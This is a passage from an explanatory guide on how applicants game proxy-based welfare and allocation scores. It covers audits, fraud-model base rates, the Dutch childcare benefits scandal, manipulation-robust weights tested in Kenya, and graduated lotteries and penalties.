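They were apparently better off than their reported earnings suggested. One study the guide cites used a similar method to estimate how much money was held offshore by people who had manipulated their reported wealth to reduce a wealth tax.

Outcome tests work poorly when the benefit changes the outcome. If a family uses its cash payments to start a successful shop, its later income doesn't prove it was never poor. An unusual route may also exist to help people with a different kind of need, such as heart patients who are hard to match with a donor.

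### Random audits and matched registers

An agency that investigates only suspicious files learns how often its suspicions are right, but not how much gaming it overlooks. A random audit can estimate the total amount of gaming. Suppose an agency picks 400 of its 20,000 files at random, visits the families and finds false answers in 20 of the files. The estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% range of roughly 3% to 7%, or about 600 to 1,400 families in the whole programme. Random audits are an expensive way to catch cheats, because most visits uncover nothing wrong.

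An audit can find only what an inspector can still check. If a family lent its cow to a neighbour for the day of the first interview, an unannounced visit might find the cow back in the shed, but an announced visit probably wouldn't. A worker who gave up a Saturday shift to stay under the earnings limit would pass any audit, because the reported earnings are true.

Matching registers costs less per family, since a computer can compare every applicant's answers with the tax office's wage records or the list of car owners. But honest applicants can also produce mismatches. If the tax office holds last year's wages, someone who lost a job in January will seem to be hiding an income. The agency can also match a name or identity number to the wrong person. If it checks 500,000 honest families and links 0.5% of them to someone else's wages, 2,500 families will look like cheats. Matching also misses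 informal wages, as in Uruguay.

### From a pattern to an accusation

Records can provide overwhelming evidence that a group contains cheats but only weak evidence against any one member. In the bunching example, 120 of the 460 people just below the limit had moved there. An official who accused all 460 of cheating would be wrong about 340 of them, or 74%, and possibly more, because some of the 120 might have reduced their hours legally.

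False accusations are especially common when few people cheat. Suppose that 2% of the 100,000 families on a benefit cheat, and that a computer model flags 80% of the cheats and only 5% of the honest families. It flags 1,600 of the 2,000 cheats, but also 4,900 of the 98,000 honest families. Three out of four flagged families are therefore innocent. In general, if p is the share who cheat, s the share of cheats whom the model flags and f the share of honest families whom it flags, the share of flagged families who really cheat is

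p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

If 20% of families cheated, 80% of the families flagged by the same model would be cheating. That share would be higher only because more families cheated, since the model would be no better at detecting them.

A second check can help a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose that investigators visit all 6,500 flagged families, and that they too recognise 80% of cheats and wrongly suspect 5% of honest families. They will suspect 1,280 cheats and 245 honest families, so 84% of their suspicions will be correct. But if they know about the flag and assume there must be a reason for it, they will repeat many of the model's mistakes.

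### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office stopped the childcare benefits of many parents and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Under such a rule, a parent who had received €12,000 and claimed €200 too much could owe the full €12,000. Tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud.

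The tax office chose whom to check partly by using a risk classification model, which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examined. The model scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors, and it adjusted itself with experience. Staff then reviewed the applications with the highest scores, without an explanation of why they had scored so high. According to Dutch News (2021), one input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Two families with identical claims could therefore have different chances of being investigated because one applicant was not a Dutch citizen.

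Amnesty itself called this algorithm a small but important part of the scandal in *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), its answers to common questions about the report. That seems more accurate than blaming the scandal on the algorithm, as news reports often do. A risk score can send an inspector to the wrong family, but officials decided to treat errors as fraud and demand all the money back. A parliamentary committee called the result an "unparalleled wrong" and found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part, according to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020).

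The scandal led the government to resign. Some parents lost their homes, and marriages broke up. Social workers removed over 1,600 children from affected families, though some might have been removed even if the tax office had not pursued their parents. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that most of the falsely accused had low incomes, and that ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately.

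The state then had to work out whom it had wronged. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each victim was entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400, for a total of roughly €1.8 billion. By early 2024, the government had also taken over or cancelled €887 million of parents' debts, most of them connected with the scandal, according to NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024).

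This effort also produced errors. About 14,740 of the recognised victims had failed a quick first check, and officials recognised them only after a fuller assessment in which the parents could tell their story. More recently, the newspaper NRC reported the opposite error, citing seven people closely involved and internal documents. These sources indicated that at least 20,000 parents had received €30,000 or more without being victims, despite warnings from officials (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026).

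If NRC is right, nearly half of the recognised parents were not victims, and the state paid them at least €600 million. The number of real victims among applicants would then be closer to 24,000 than 44,000. NRC's figure comes largely from unnamed sources and doesn't mean that these parents lied. The ministry, which had been far too ready to see fraud, may have become reluctant to refuse anyone.

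### Fraud models after the scandal

Other welfare agencies have used similar models. Vice reported that a UN expert had criticized SyRI, another Dutch system for predicting fraud, for targeting poor people and ethnic minorities, and that the system was later found to violate European human rights law. Rotterdam scored people on welfare using 315 characteristics, including caseworkers' subjective observations, according to a WIRED article that 1619 Education reprinted. The characteristics did not include ethnicity, but some could act as proxies for it.

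Fortune (2024) reports that Denmark's benefits agency uses about 60 algorithms to look for fraud in everything from pensions to student grants. The algorithms draw on public databases that cover residents' travel, family relationships and citizenship. Amnesty examined four of them, with some data blacked out, and found that one relied particularly on the recipient's nationality.

Leaving nationality out of a model does not guarantee that it is fair, because past investigations may have been uneven. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 families on welfare, and 5% of the families in each give false answers. If inspectors check 400 families in the first and 100 in the second, they will find 20 cheats in the first and five in the second. A model trained on the number of known cheats per family will rate the first neighbourhood four times as risky. Inspectors who follow the model will then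 return there and find more. Random audits in both neighbourhoods would show that the rates are the same.

The dispute over such models continued in May 2026, when a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026). Agencies that stop using models will still have to decide whom to check, and tips from the public are not obviously more reliable. In Chicago, the four classes that officials retested because of anonymous complaints lost 6.8 points in reading, less than half the drop in the classes that Jacob and Levitt had ranked as most suspicious.

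## Choosing proxies and weights that applicants will respond to

Designers choose the proxies and set their point values before officials decide whom to investigate. Designers cannot foresee every trick, but much of the gaming described so far depended on facts that were available before launch. For example, before Danish officials began ranking applicants by travel time, they could have found out that pupils could change their registered address online.

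A designer can ask who records each proxy, how much money or effort it takes to change, and whether anyone can check the change. The designer can also ask who will know the weights in the overall score and how much an applicant stands to gain from it.

### Questions for a housing score

Take an invented council that offers its subsidised flats to the applicants with the most points.

| Proxy | Points | Who records it | What it costs to change | Can the council check it? |
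|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Crowding | 10 for each person beyond one per room | The applicant | Almost nothing, if a cousin agrees to be listed | Only by visiting, and the cousin may be there that day |
| Illness made worse by the home | 15 | The applicant's doctor | A consultation | Only by paying for a second doctor |
| Threat of eviction | 20 | The landlord | A favour from a friendly landlord | Not from a letter alone |
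| Waiting time | 1 per month | The council | Nothing, for anyone who joins early | Yes |

Each month of waiting earns one point, so the points from a doctor's letter can bring a move forward by about 15 months. If a council flat saves a family 300 a month in rent, the letter is worth about 4,500, and a consultation might cost 50. The doctor gains nothing by exaggerating and may refuse, but the patient can try another doctor.

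The landlord's letter is worth even more, about 6,000. The council could require a court order, which a landlord can't issue, but that would exclude tenants who leave as soon as the landlord asks, and they may be the ones who know least about their rights.

Applicants can game waiting time even though they can't speed it up and the council keeps the record. Joining the housing list is free, so a well-advised 18-year-old will join years before needing a flat. The council could avoid this by counting only the months since it confirmed that the applicant needed housing.

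Crowding is the hardest proxy to fix. An inspector can count the beds but can't tell who sleeps in them every night. Some families will also choose to live in more crowded conditions, by turning down a larger home or letting a brother stay on. Their records would be accurate, so no check would reveal that the rule had made their housing worse.

The council should assume that applicants know the points table. Council caseworkers use it every day, and housing charities would probably work it out within months even if the council never published it.

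### How weights move proxies

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, and Kaur and colleagues use much the same model to turn these questions into a calculation. The score is a weighted sum of the proxies, and θ is the list of weights. Changing a proxy by an amount a costs the applicant ½ha², so each further unit of change costs more than the last, and h is larger for proxies that are harder to change.

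If a point is worth 1 to the applicant, changing one proxy by a brings in θa. The applicant stops when the next bit of change would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when ha = θ. The proxy therefore moves by θ/h, and the score rises by θ × θ/h = θ²/h. For several proxies, the costs form a matrix H, and the results are

change in the proxies = H⁻¹θ

rise in the score = θᵀH⁻¹θ

Suppose the council grades illness and crowding on numerical scales and gives each a weight of 2. Its own doctor assesses illness, so the cost h is 10, but applicants declare crowding themselves, at a cost of 1. Applicants move the illness grade by 2/10 = 0.2 and the crowding grade by 2/1 = 2. The score rises by

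2 × 0.2 + 2 × 2 = 4.4

Nearly all of this rise comes from crowding. Halving the weight on crowding reduces the change in that proxy to 1 and the total rise to 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. Halving the weight on illness instead reduces the rise only to 4.1. The rise depends on the square of each weight because, when a weight is smaller, applicants change the proxy less and each change counts for less. Doubling the value of a point only doubles the rise.

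The matrix H also allows for changes that help with more than one proxy. For instance, listing a cousin could raise both the crowding grade and the recorded household size. When changing one proxy makes another easier to change, it can be best to reduce the weights on both.

If all applicants have the same costs, every score rises by 4.4, so the ranking stays the same and the council can subtract the increase. Each family still wastes effort worth 2.2 in this example.

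Scores become less accurate when some applicants can game them more easily than others. Suppose that half the families never game, while the other half find it twice as easy as assumed above. The gamers' scores then rise by 8.8, and the average rise is still 4.4. After the council subtracts 4.4 from everyone's score, the gamers' scores are 4.4 too high and the other families' scores are 4.4 too low. Halving the weight on crowding narrows the gap between the two groups from 8.8 to 2.8, but also makes the score respond less to real crowding.

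Subtracting a constant is risky even when gaming is equally hard for all applicants, because the council may not know how hard it is. Kaur and colleagues give an example with one proxy whose correct weight, without gaming, is 1. Gaming adds between 0.5 and 2.5 to the score, and the authority subtracts the midpoint, 1.5. The correction is perfect if gaming adds exactly 1.5, but in the worst case it leaves a squared error of 1. Halving the weight and subtracting nothing adds a squared error of 0.25, because the score makes less use of the proxy. Gaming adds at most another 0.39 to the squared error, for a total of at most 0.64. The smaller weight is therefore worse when the authority's guess is right but better when the guess is badly wrong.

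### Measuring gaming costs in Kenya

To use this model, an agency needs to know the gaming costs, and it can't learn them from a survey in which nobody had a reason to game. Björkegren and colleagues measured them by paying people to change their behaviour. With the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and gave them an app that recorded how they used their phones. They based it on the apps of Kenyan lenders, who use such data to decide how much to lend.

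In some weeks, participants received the same payment whatever they did, so the researchers could observe their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app offered a random amount for a randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Because the offers were random, the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the payments. The table shows some of the estimated costs and the change in behaviour they imply for a typical participant offered one cent each time.

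| Behaviour | Estimated cost (h) | Implied weekly increase for one cent each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Receiving texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Complicated measures, such as how much the number of texts varied from day to day, were even harder to change. A participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as one at the 10th. Participants' own ratings of their skill with technology predicted only a little of this difference.

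The researchers then compared two ways of choosing weights. The standard rule used the weights that best predicted a trait, such as income, from natural behaviour. The robust rule adjusted the weights for expected gaming. In the income formula, it cut the weight on sent texts by almost three-quarters but cut the weight on outgoing calls by only 13%. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings a week for using their phones like, for example, a high earner or someone who did well on an intelligence test. The researchers chose at random which rule participants faced and whether they saw the formula, which came with a calculator for trying out different behaviours.

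The next table shows the typical difference, in dollars, between what participants received and what they should have received for their true traits. It combines all the traits the researchers tried to predict.

| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Robust | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula increased its error by 23%. A disclosed robust formula had an error 9.3% higher than the secret standard one. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, put this difference at about 8%. When both formulas were disclosed, the robust one's error was 11% smaller, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For income alone, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

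None of these rules was accurate. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, and the typical error was larger than the average payment. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how the two rules compare than about whether a welfare agency should use phone records.

The 23% is also less reliable than it looks. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report a check that excludes people they had earlier paid to change the behaviours in the formula. Among the rest, the standard rule's error was 5.12 when the formula was secret and 4.68 when it was disclosed, so disclosure did not seem to increase the error, though the figure for the secret formula is imprecise. The robust rule still had a lower error under disclosure, at 4.11.

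Most agencies could not run such an experiment before launch, but they could ask people to guess how hard each behaviour is to change. The researchers asked 171 people, most of them online workers in the United States, how much Kenyans would change various behaviours for a given payment. The guesses correlated only loosely (0.30) with the measured difficulty, but simulations suggested that they would still improve the income formula. Its expected error after disclosure was 3.88 with standard weights, 3.64 with weights based on the guesses and 3.59 with weights based on the measurements. The guesses made almost no difference to the intelligence formula. One respondent also pointed out that people could call a friend and leave the line open all day to collect a payment for every second. Showing a draft rule to a few inventive outsiders might be worthwhile just to find such tricks.

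### Why smaller weights can be more accurate

An agency usually chooses the weights that best fit its data and updates them when the fit gets worse. Frankel and Kartik show that the agency can do better by choosing smaller weights than the data seem to justify.

Suppose that an agency wants to pay each family an amount equal to its need, which is its natural score η. The payment rises by β for every point of the shown score, and a family with gaming ability γ raises its score by βγ. The payment, apart from a constant, is then

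β(η + βγ) = βη + β²γ

This differs from the family's need in two ways. The payment makes too little use of need when β is below 1, and it includes an unwanted reward for gaming ability. If need and gaming ability both have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, and a constant removes the average inflation, the expected squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

| Weight (β) | Error from underusing need | Error from gaming | Total |
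|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.682 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 0.590 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

In data from before the launch, the best weight is 1. Once families respond to it, the rule is no more accurate than paying everybody the same amount. If the agency keeps fitting new weights to new data, it may settle at 0.682, where the weight that best fits the latest data is the one already in use. But the error is smallest at 0.590. These three weights are close to the 1, 0.7 and 0.6 in Frankel and Kartik's illustration.

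A weight of 0.682 fits the existing data best, so reducing it slightly hardly affects the fit but immediately reduces gaming, which makes the next round of scores more informative. In this example, however, most of the improvement comes from abandoning the weight of 1. Going from 0.682 to 0.590 reduces the remaining error by only about 9%.

The agency also has to keep the weight at 0.590 when its own analysts suggest raising it. At that weight, families game less and the scores are more reliable, so a regression on the new data would give a weight of about 0.74. If the agency adopts the higher weight, gaming will increase again. A bank might find it hard to keep the lower weight, since competitors could make fuller use of the same credit data. A welfare agency without competitors can do so more easily, though it may have to explain why it isn't using the formula that fits best.

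Frankel and Kartik consider only accuracy. What families spend on gaming would be a further reason for smaller weights. They also assume that gaming has no value in itself, so their argument doesn't apply directly to an exam that encourages pupils to learn.

Weights that are repeatedly refitted may never settle. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule with three proxies and chose conditions in which gaming does a lot of damage. The weight on the most easily gamed proxy alternated between large and almost zero. In the first few rounds, the squared error after launch swung between about 1,500 and 4,200, compared with 7 for weights that allowed for gaming from the start. Yet each new set of weights fitted the previous round's data well, with an error below 2, so an analyst who checked only the fit would have missed the problem. In the appendix, fitting the weights to the data from all earlier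 rounds together also brought the error down to about 7. An agency that updates its formula therefore has good reason to keep the data it collected before launch.

### Keeping a proxy that people can game

An easily gamed proxy can still be useful if it is given the right weight. In the last table, giving the only proxy a weight of 0.590 removes about 70% of the error, while dropping it, which means a weight of 0, is as bad as ignoring the gaming altogether. Medicare dropped two easily gamed diagnoses from its payment formula. Dropping a proxy amounts to assuming that it takes no effort to fake and that the remaining ones are impossible to fake.

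With several proxies, the decision also depends on what else is in the formula. Kaur and colleagues studied this in June 2026 for authorities that can't redesign a formula from scratch but can drop proxies and shrink the remaining weights. They shrank the weights with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and uses a single setting to control the strength of the penalty for the whole formula. They found that it is generally not best to choose which proxies to drop by how easily people can game each one.

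A proxy that predicts need well may be worth keeping if it is about as easy to game as the others, because a single penalty can then shrink all their weights by a suitable amount. If it is far easier to game, the same penalty will be too weak for it or too strong for the others. Dropping it then makes more sense, especially if another proxy contains nearly the same information. For example, a council might drop declared crowding if the number of children on the school register is almost as informative and harder to fake.

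An authority that picks the best set of proxies before reducing their weights may end up with the wrong set, because a proxy that does harm at its full weight can be useful at a lower one. If the law requires a proxy, the authority can try to make it harder to fake, for instance by asking for better evidence.

Kaur and colleagues tested their method on simulated records for 5,000 Medicare patients, covering 30 medical conditions. Health policy researchers had proposed removing the ten groups of diagnoses that contributed most to heavier coding by private insurers, and six of these groups appeared in the data. A formula that kept 25 conditions, including all those in the six groups, had about 40% less error after gaming than one that kept all 30 and only shrank the weights. It also did better than a formula that dropped the six groups. Keeping 20 conditions worked best, but keeping 25 was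 nearly as good.

The model also generated the insurers' responses, so this is evidence of what would happen if insurers behaved as the model assumes, not of how real insurers would react to the new weights. Simulations using the Kenyan data gave more mixed results. Restricting the formulas to the harder-to-game half of the behaviours lowered the expected error after disclosure from 3.88 to 3.60 for income, almost as low as the robust rule's 3.59, but raised it very slightly for intelligence. Dropping the easily gamed proxies is therefore sometimes a good shortcut, but a designer has to test it.

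### When more criteria are harder to enforce

In the linear model, adding proxies can reduce gaming. If a formula has a single proxy with a weight of 4 and a cost of 1, applicants raise their scores by 16. Splitting that weight equally among four proxies with the same cost reduces the rise to 4, or 1 per proxy. An applicant would have to fake four things instead of one to get the same gain as before.

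That protection largely disappears if an official fills in the answers. An official who is already falsifying a form can alter four answers almost as easily as one. A longer form also makes the result harder for outsiders to check. Neighbours and auditors can see that a family with a tractor shouldn't get a benefit for people without land or machinery, but they can't tell whether a family should have scored 46 or 48.

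*Targeting with Agents* (Niehaus, Atanassova and colleagues, 2013) analyses a proxy means test run by officials who may take bribes. It shows that using more indicators of poverty can make targeting worse, because a formula that predicts poverty better may be harder to enforce. Suppose a simple rule would give 20 of every 100 benefits to the wrong families even if officials were honest, and officials could sell another 3 without attracting attention. A longer formula might reduce the honest mistakes to 12 but let officials sell 15, so the number of benefits going to the wrong families would rise from 23 to 27.

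*Targeting with Agents*, by Niehaus and colleagues, examined whether the conditions for this trade-off existed in India, where officials issued Below Poverty Line cards meant for poor households. Less eligible households paid larger bribes and were less likely to have a card, so the official criteria had some influence. But according to a summary of the paper, both effects were weak and officials often broke the rules. The results suggest that enforcement was a serious problem, but they don't prove that a shorter list of criteria would have directed more cards to the poor.

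Kaur and colleagues find reasons to keep more proxies and Niehaus and colleagues find reasons to use fewer, but they consider different risks. Additional proxies are most useful when they come from separate sources, such as a school register and a court, because no single person can alter them all. They protect much less when one local official enters every answer.

### Secret and published formulas

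People can game even well-chosen weights more precisely once they know them. In Kenya, participants who knew only which trait the formula was meant to predict often guessed wrong about what to do. About 39% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction that the formula rewarded, compared with 75% among participants who saw the formula. Many of these estimates were too imprecise to mean much on their own, but the overall difference is large. Not knowing the formula may also discourage people who dislike risk, because they could go to the trouble of making a change that turns out to be worth nothing.

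However, secret formulas leak, and the people who learn them first are unlikely to be typical applicants. Colombian municipal officials got their formula from the central government. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months testing an African phone lender with 30 SIM cards. Once he had worked out how it approved loans, he took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. A broker who handles hundreds of housing applications can experiment in a way that a family applying once can't.

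Keeping the formula secret can therefore reduce total gaming while making access to it less equal, and gaming distorts the ranking when it is unequal. If only applicants with a friend in the housing office know the formula, there may be fewer false scores than if it were published, but the false scores will all favour those applicants. Publishing the formula doesn't make gaming equally easy either, since some applicants will still lack a cousin to list or a willing landlord.

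Applicants also have a claim to know how an authority judged them. European data protection law requires organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions. One compromise is to publish the list of proxies but keep the weights secret. Applicants would then know which documents to bring, but not which false answer would gain them the most. This compromise works best if local staff don't know the weights either, which is difficult when they have to explain decisions to applicants.

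Robust weights reduce the accuracy lost by publishing the whole formula, and they sacrifice little accuracy if it stays secret. When participants were not paid to change their behaviour, the Kenyan robust rule had an error about 2% larger than the standard one. The model predicted that a disclosed robust rule would have an error 9.8% higher than a secret standard one, close to the 9.3% that the researchers measured. An agency could make a similar estimate before deciding whether to publish, although it would first need to measure the gaming costs.

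Publishing the criteria also helps to correct mistakes unrelated to gaming. If a clerk records three rooms for a family that has two, the family loses crowding points. The family is much more likely to notice the error if it knows that the council counts rooms.

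## Choosing thresholds, lotteries, audits and application burdens

Once a council has settled its points table, it still has to decide how to use it. It can house everyone above a threshold, run a lottery in which the chance of being housed rises gradually with the score, audit some answers, or make the application more demanding. These choices affect how much gaming takes place even if the proxies and their weights stay the same.

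### Letting the chance rise gradually

Perez-Richet and Skreta work out how gentle a slope has to be to remove the reason to fake. They call a rule falsification-proof if the chance of a benefit never rises between two scores by more than it costs to fake the difference. For a benefit worth 1, this means that for every natural score s and every other score t,

α(t) − α(s) ≤ c(t|s)

In the earlier example, applicants' scores ran evenly from 0 to 100, those at 50 or more were deserving, and faking cost 0.02 a point. Suppose the authority now gives the benefit to everyone at 75 or above and nobody below 25, and holds a lottery for those in between, with the chance of winning rising evenly from 0 to 100%. Each extra point in that range adds 2 percentage points to the chance, which is worth 0.02, the same as the cost of faking it. Nobody gains by faking, so an applicant at 40 keeps that score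 and has a 30% chance.

To compare this with the fixed thresholds of 50 and 100, let the value of giving someone the benefit be their score minus 50. Giving it to someone at 80 adds 30, and giving it to someone at 40 subtracts 10. The total, which Perez-Richet and Skreta call allocative surplus, is highest when every deserving applicant and no one else gets the benefit.

| Rule | Benefits per 100 applicants | Benefits to the undeserving | Share of best possible surplus | Average cost of faking per applicant | Average gain per applicant after costs |
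|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Threshold at 50 | 100 | 50 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Threshold at 100 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance rises from 25 to 75 | 50 | 6 | 92% | 0 | 0.50 |

The graduated rule gives out as many benefits as the threshold of 100, wastes nothing on faking and leaves no applicant worse off. For example, under the threshold, an applicant at 60 had to spend 0.80 on faking to get a benefit worth 1, for a net gain of 0.20. Under the graduated rule, the same applicant spends nothing and has a 70% chance of the benefit, for an expected gain of 0.70. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that applicants at every score do at least as well under the best honest rule as under the rule that maximises surplus, provided that faking doesn't become more expensive per point as the lie grows.

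The drawback is that the rule refuses one in eight deserving applicants, and gives their places to people with scores between 25 and 50.

If there are fewer places, the authority can move the slope to the right. With places for only a quarter of applicants, the chance of getting one would rise from 0 at 50 to 1 at 100. This keeps about 89% of the surplus the authority could get by giving the places to the top quarter.

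### How steep the slope can be

The right shape depends on how the effort or money needed to fake grows with the size of the lie. If small lies take a lot of either for what they achieve, as with emissions software or a forged letter, the best honest rule is S-shaped. The chance rises fastest near 50, where a steep rise does most to separate deserving from undeserving applicants, and more slowly at either end.

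When each further point costs more than the last, the rule is a straight line whose slope equals the cost of the first point. If the first point costs nothing, the line must be flat, which means ignoring the score. In the models behind the smaller weights in Kenya and Medicare, the first bit of gaming costs almost nothing. It then makes more sense to accept some gaming and keep it small than to insist on perfect honesty.

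If any lie carries a fixed cost, such as a bad conscience, the chance of approval can jump in the middle of the slope. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026) show in the online appendix to their paper that the best jump is as large as the fixed cost and comes exactly at the eligibility threshold. Suppose that any lie costs 0.30 on top of the 0.02 a point. The chance of approval can then rise from 0 at 32.5 to 35% just below 50, jump to 65% at 50, and reach 100% at 67.5. This keeps about 97% of the best possible surplus and refuses only 6% of deserving applicants. If any lie cost as much as the benefit is worth, the authority could use the threshold of 50 alone.

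An authority that overestimates the cost of faking can lose more than half of the best possible surplus. If faking really costs 0.016 a point, each point on the slope from 25 to 75 is worth more than it costs. Everyone with a natural score between 12.5 and 75 then fakes a score of 75, and the programme gives out 87.5 benefits per 100 applicants instead of 50, keeping only 44% of the best possible surplus. A gentler slope, from about 19 to 81, would have prevented the faking and kept 87%. An authority that is unsure of the cost should therefore make the slope gentler than its best guess suggests.

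Applicants also differ in how easily they can fake. To keep everybody honest, the authority has to set the slope for those who can fake most easily. If half the applicants can fake for 0.01 a point, the chance has to rise gradually over the whole range of scores from 0 to 100, which keeps only two-thirds of the surplus and refuses a quarter of the deserving. Keeping everybody honest would require the same slope even if only one applicant in a hundred could fake that easily. In that case, leaving the slope at 25 to 75 and letting those few people cheat would hand out only about half an extra benefit per 100 applicants, so a sensible authority would probably accept the cheating.

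Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider groups that officials can tell apart and applicants can't falsely claim to belong to. A housing office could make the chance of acceptance rise more steeply with the score for tenants whose employers report their wages than for the self-employed. This would reduce mistakes among the employees, but two applicants with the same score would have different chances because of how they earn their living.

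### When honesty is the best policy

An authority that cares only about who gets the benefit can do better with a stricter threshold, such as 100, than by insisting on honesty. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) reaches the same conclusion for tests in general.

In their later model, the best rule gives applicants no reason to fake, provided the authority gives enough weight to what applicants spend on faking or to the harm faking does to others, such as the loss of trust after the German liver scandal. The case for such a rule is stronger when faking costs more, because the rule can then be steeper. It is also stronger when the score is only weakly linked to worth, because mistakes around the threshold then matter less.

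In the worked example, the graduated rule loses about 1.04 points of worth per applicant compared with the threshold of 100, but saves 0.25 of a benefit in faking costs. It is therefore better if the authority would give up more than 4.2 points of worth to save faking costs equal to one benefit. This condition is not demanding, since deserving applicants are worth 25 points on average.

Proving that no other rule could do better requires a stronger condition. Perez-Richet and Skreta give one for an authority that counts faking only as a harm to others. It uses the score at which an applicant's worth equals the weight the authority puts on that harm. Faking from the real threshold up to that score must cost at least as much as the benefit is worth. In this example, the weight would have to be 50, the worth of the most deserving applicant. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so keeping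 applicants honest could also be best at lower weights.

In the paper's own examples, the honest rule seems worth the lost surplus. In one family of cases, applicants' total gain after costs is up to 144% higher under the honest rule than under the rule that maximises surplus, while the authority loses 6.25% of its surplus. The advantage to applicants shrinks when the cost of faking is much lower or much higher.

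### Drawing lots between near-equals

Few people would be happy to lose a flat in a draw to someone in less need. Under the graduated rule, two families at 60 have identical claims, but one may get a flat while the other gets nothing. A family at 70 can lose to one at 30.

A fixed threshold also treats near-equals differently, since a family scoring 50 gets the full benefit and one scoring 49 gets nothing. The authority can at least tell the family at 49 why it was refused, though the reason is a single point that may come from a scoring error. The more serious objection to a lottery is that the authority knowingly refuses some people it believes are deserving in order to remove the temptation for others to game the score.

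Cash programmes can avoid a lottery by paying part of the benefit. A family scoring 60 would receive 70% of the full amount for certain instead of a 70% chance of all of it. If the value to the family is proportional to the money, the reward for faking a point is the same as in the lottery. Partial payment doesn't work for benefits that can't be divided, such as a kidney or a school place.

Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, reach a related result without requiring everyone to be honest. In their model, applicants compete for a limited number of places, and the authority weighs giving places to the highest scorers against applicants' welfare. When there are places for a sizeable share of a large population, the best rule draws lots among applicants around the cutoff. Those applicants then have no reason to exaggerate, and applicants slightly above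 them benefit because they have fewer inflated scores to beat. In this model, it is never best to tolerate a small amount of faking. Within any range of scores, the authority should either remove the incentive completely or rank applicants strictly and accept the effort they put into exaggerating.

If thousands of researchers compete for a single grant, the best rule is instead close to a contest in which the highest score wins, with a lottery only among the very best. Those candidates are almost equally good, so choosing between them at random loses little, while a race between them could waste a great deal. Li and Qiu also cite research on Turkish college admissions, which found that assigning places at random among lower-scoring students reduces stress for all students.

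Such a lottery works only if the authority limits how often people can enter. If it holds a new draw every month and lets losers try again, an applicant who scores 40, with a 30% chance each time, has a 98.6% chance of winning at least once in a year. Even an applicant who scores 30 has a 72% chance. The chances then no longer rise gradually with the score, and the lottery acts almost like a threshold set much lower than the authority intended. Officials can restore the gradual rise by drawing once a year or by giving each applicant a single permanent lottery number. They also have to hold the draw in public, since an official who would alter a score for a bribe might also alter a winning number.

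### Audits and penalties

Suppose that officials audit each recipient with probability q, and that a recipient who has faked loses the benefit, worth B, and pays a penalty of F. Faking from s up to the threshold t then pays if

(1 − q) × B − q × F > c(t|s)

With the threshold at 50, a 10% chance of an audit and a penalty of 2, the left side is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. At 0.02 a point, applicants will fake up to 35 points instead of 50. Of every 50 undeserving applicants, the 15 with natural scores below 15 give up, but the other 35 still fake. The auditors catch 3.5 of them, so 31.5 per 100 applicants keep a benefit they should not have.

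To stop all faking at a threshold, audits must deter even an applicant who is one point short and can fake that point with almost no effort. This requires an audit chance of at least B / (B + F), where B is the benefit and F is the penalty for being caught. Officials must audit a third of recipients if the penalty is twice the benefit, but only a tenth if it is nine times the benefit.

A government can therefore save money on audits by raising penalties, but larger penalties also do more harm to people whom auditors wrongly accuse. Suppose that 5% of audits of honest recipients wrongly find a lie. If the penalty is twice the benefit and a third of recipients are audited, one honest recipient in 60 loses three times the benefit, counting the benefit itself. If the penalty is nine times the benefit and a tenth are audited, one in 200 loses ten times the benefit. The average loss is 5% of the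 benefit in both cases, but the second policy concentrates it on fewer families, who may be ruined, as some Dutch parents were. Poor families may also be unable to pay nine times the benefit, and then the real penalty is smaller than the official one and deters less.

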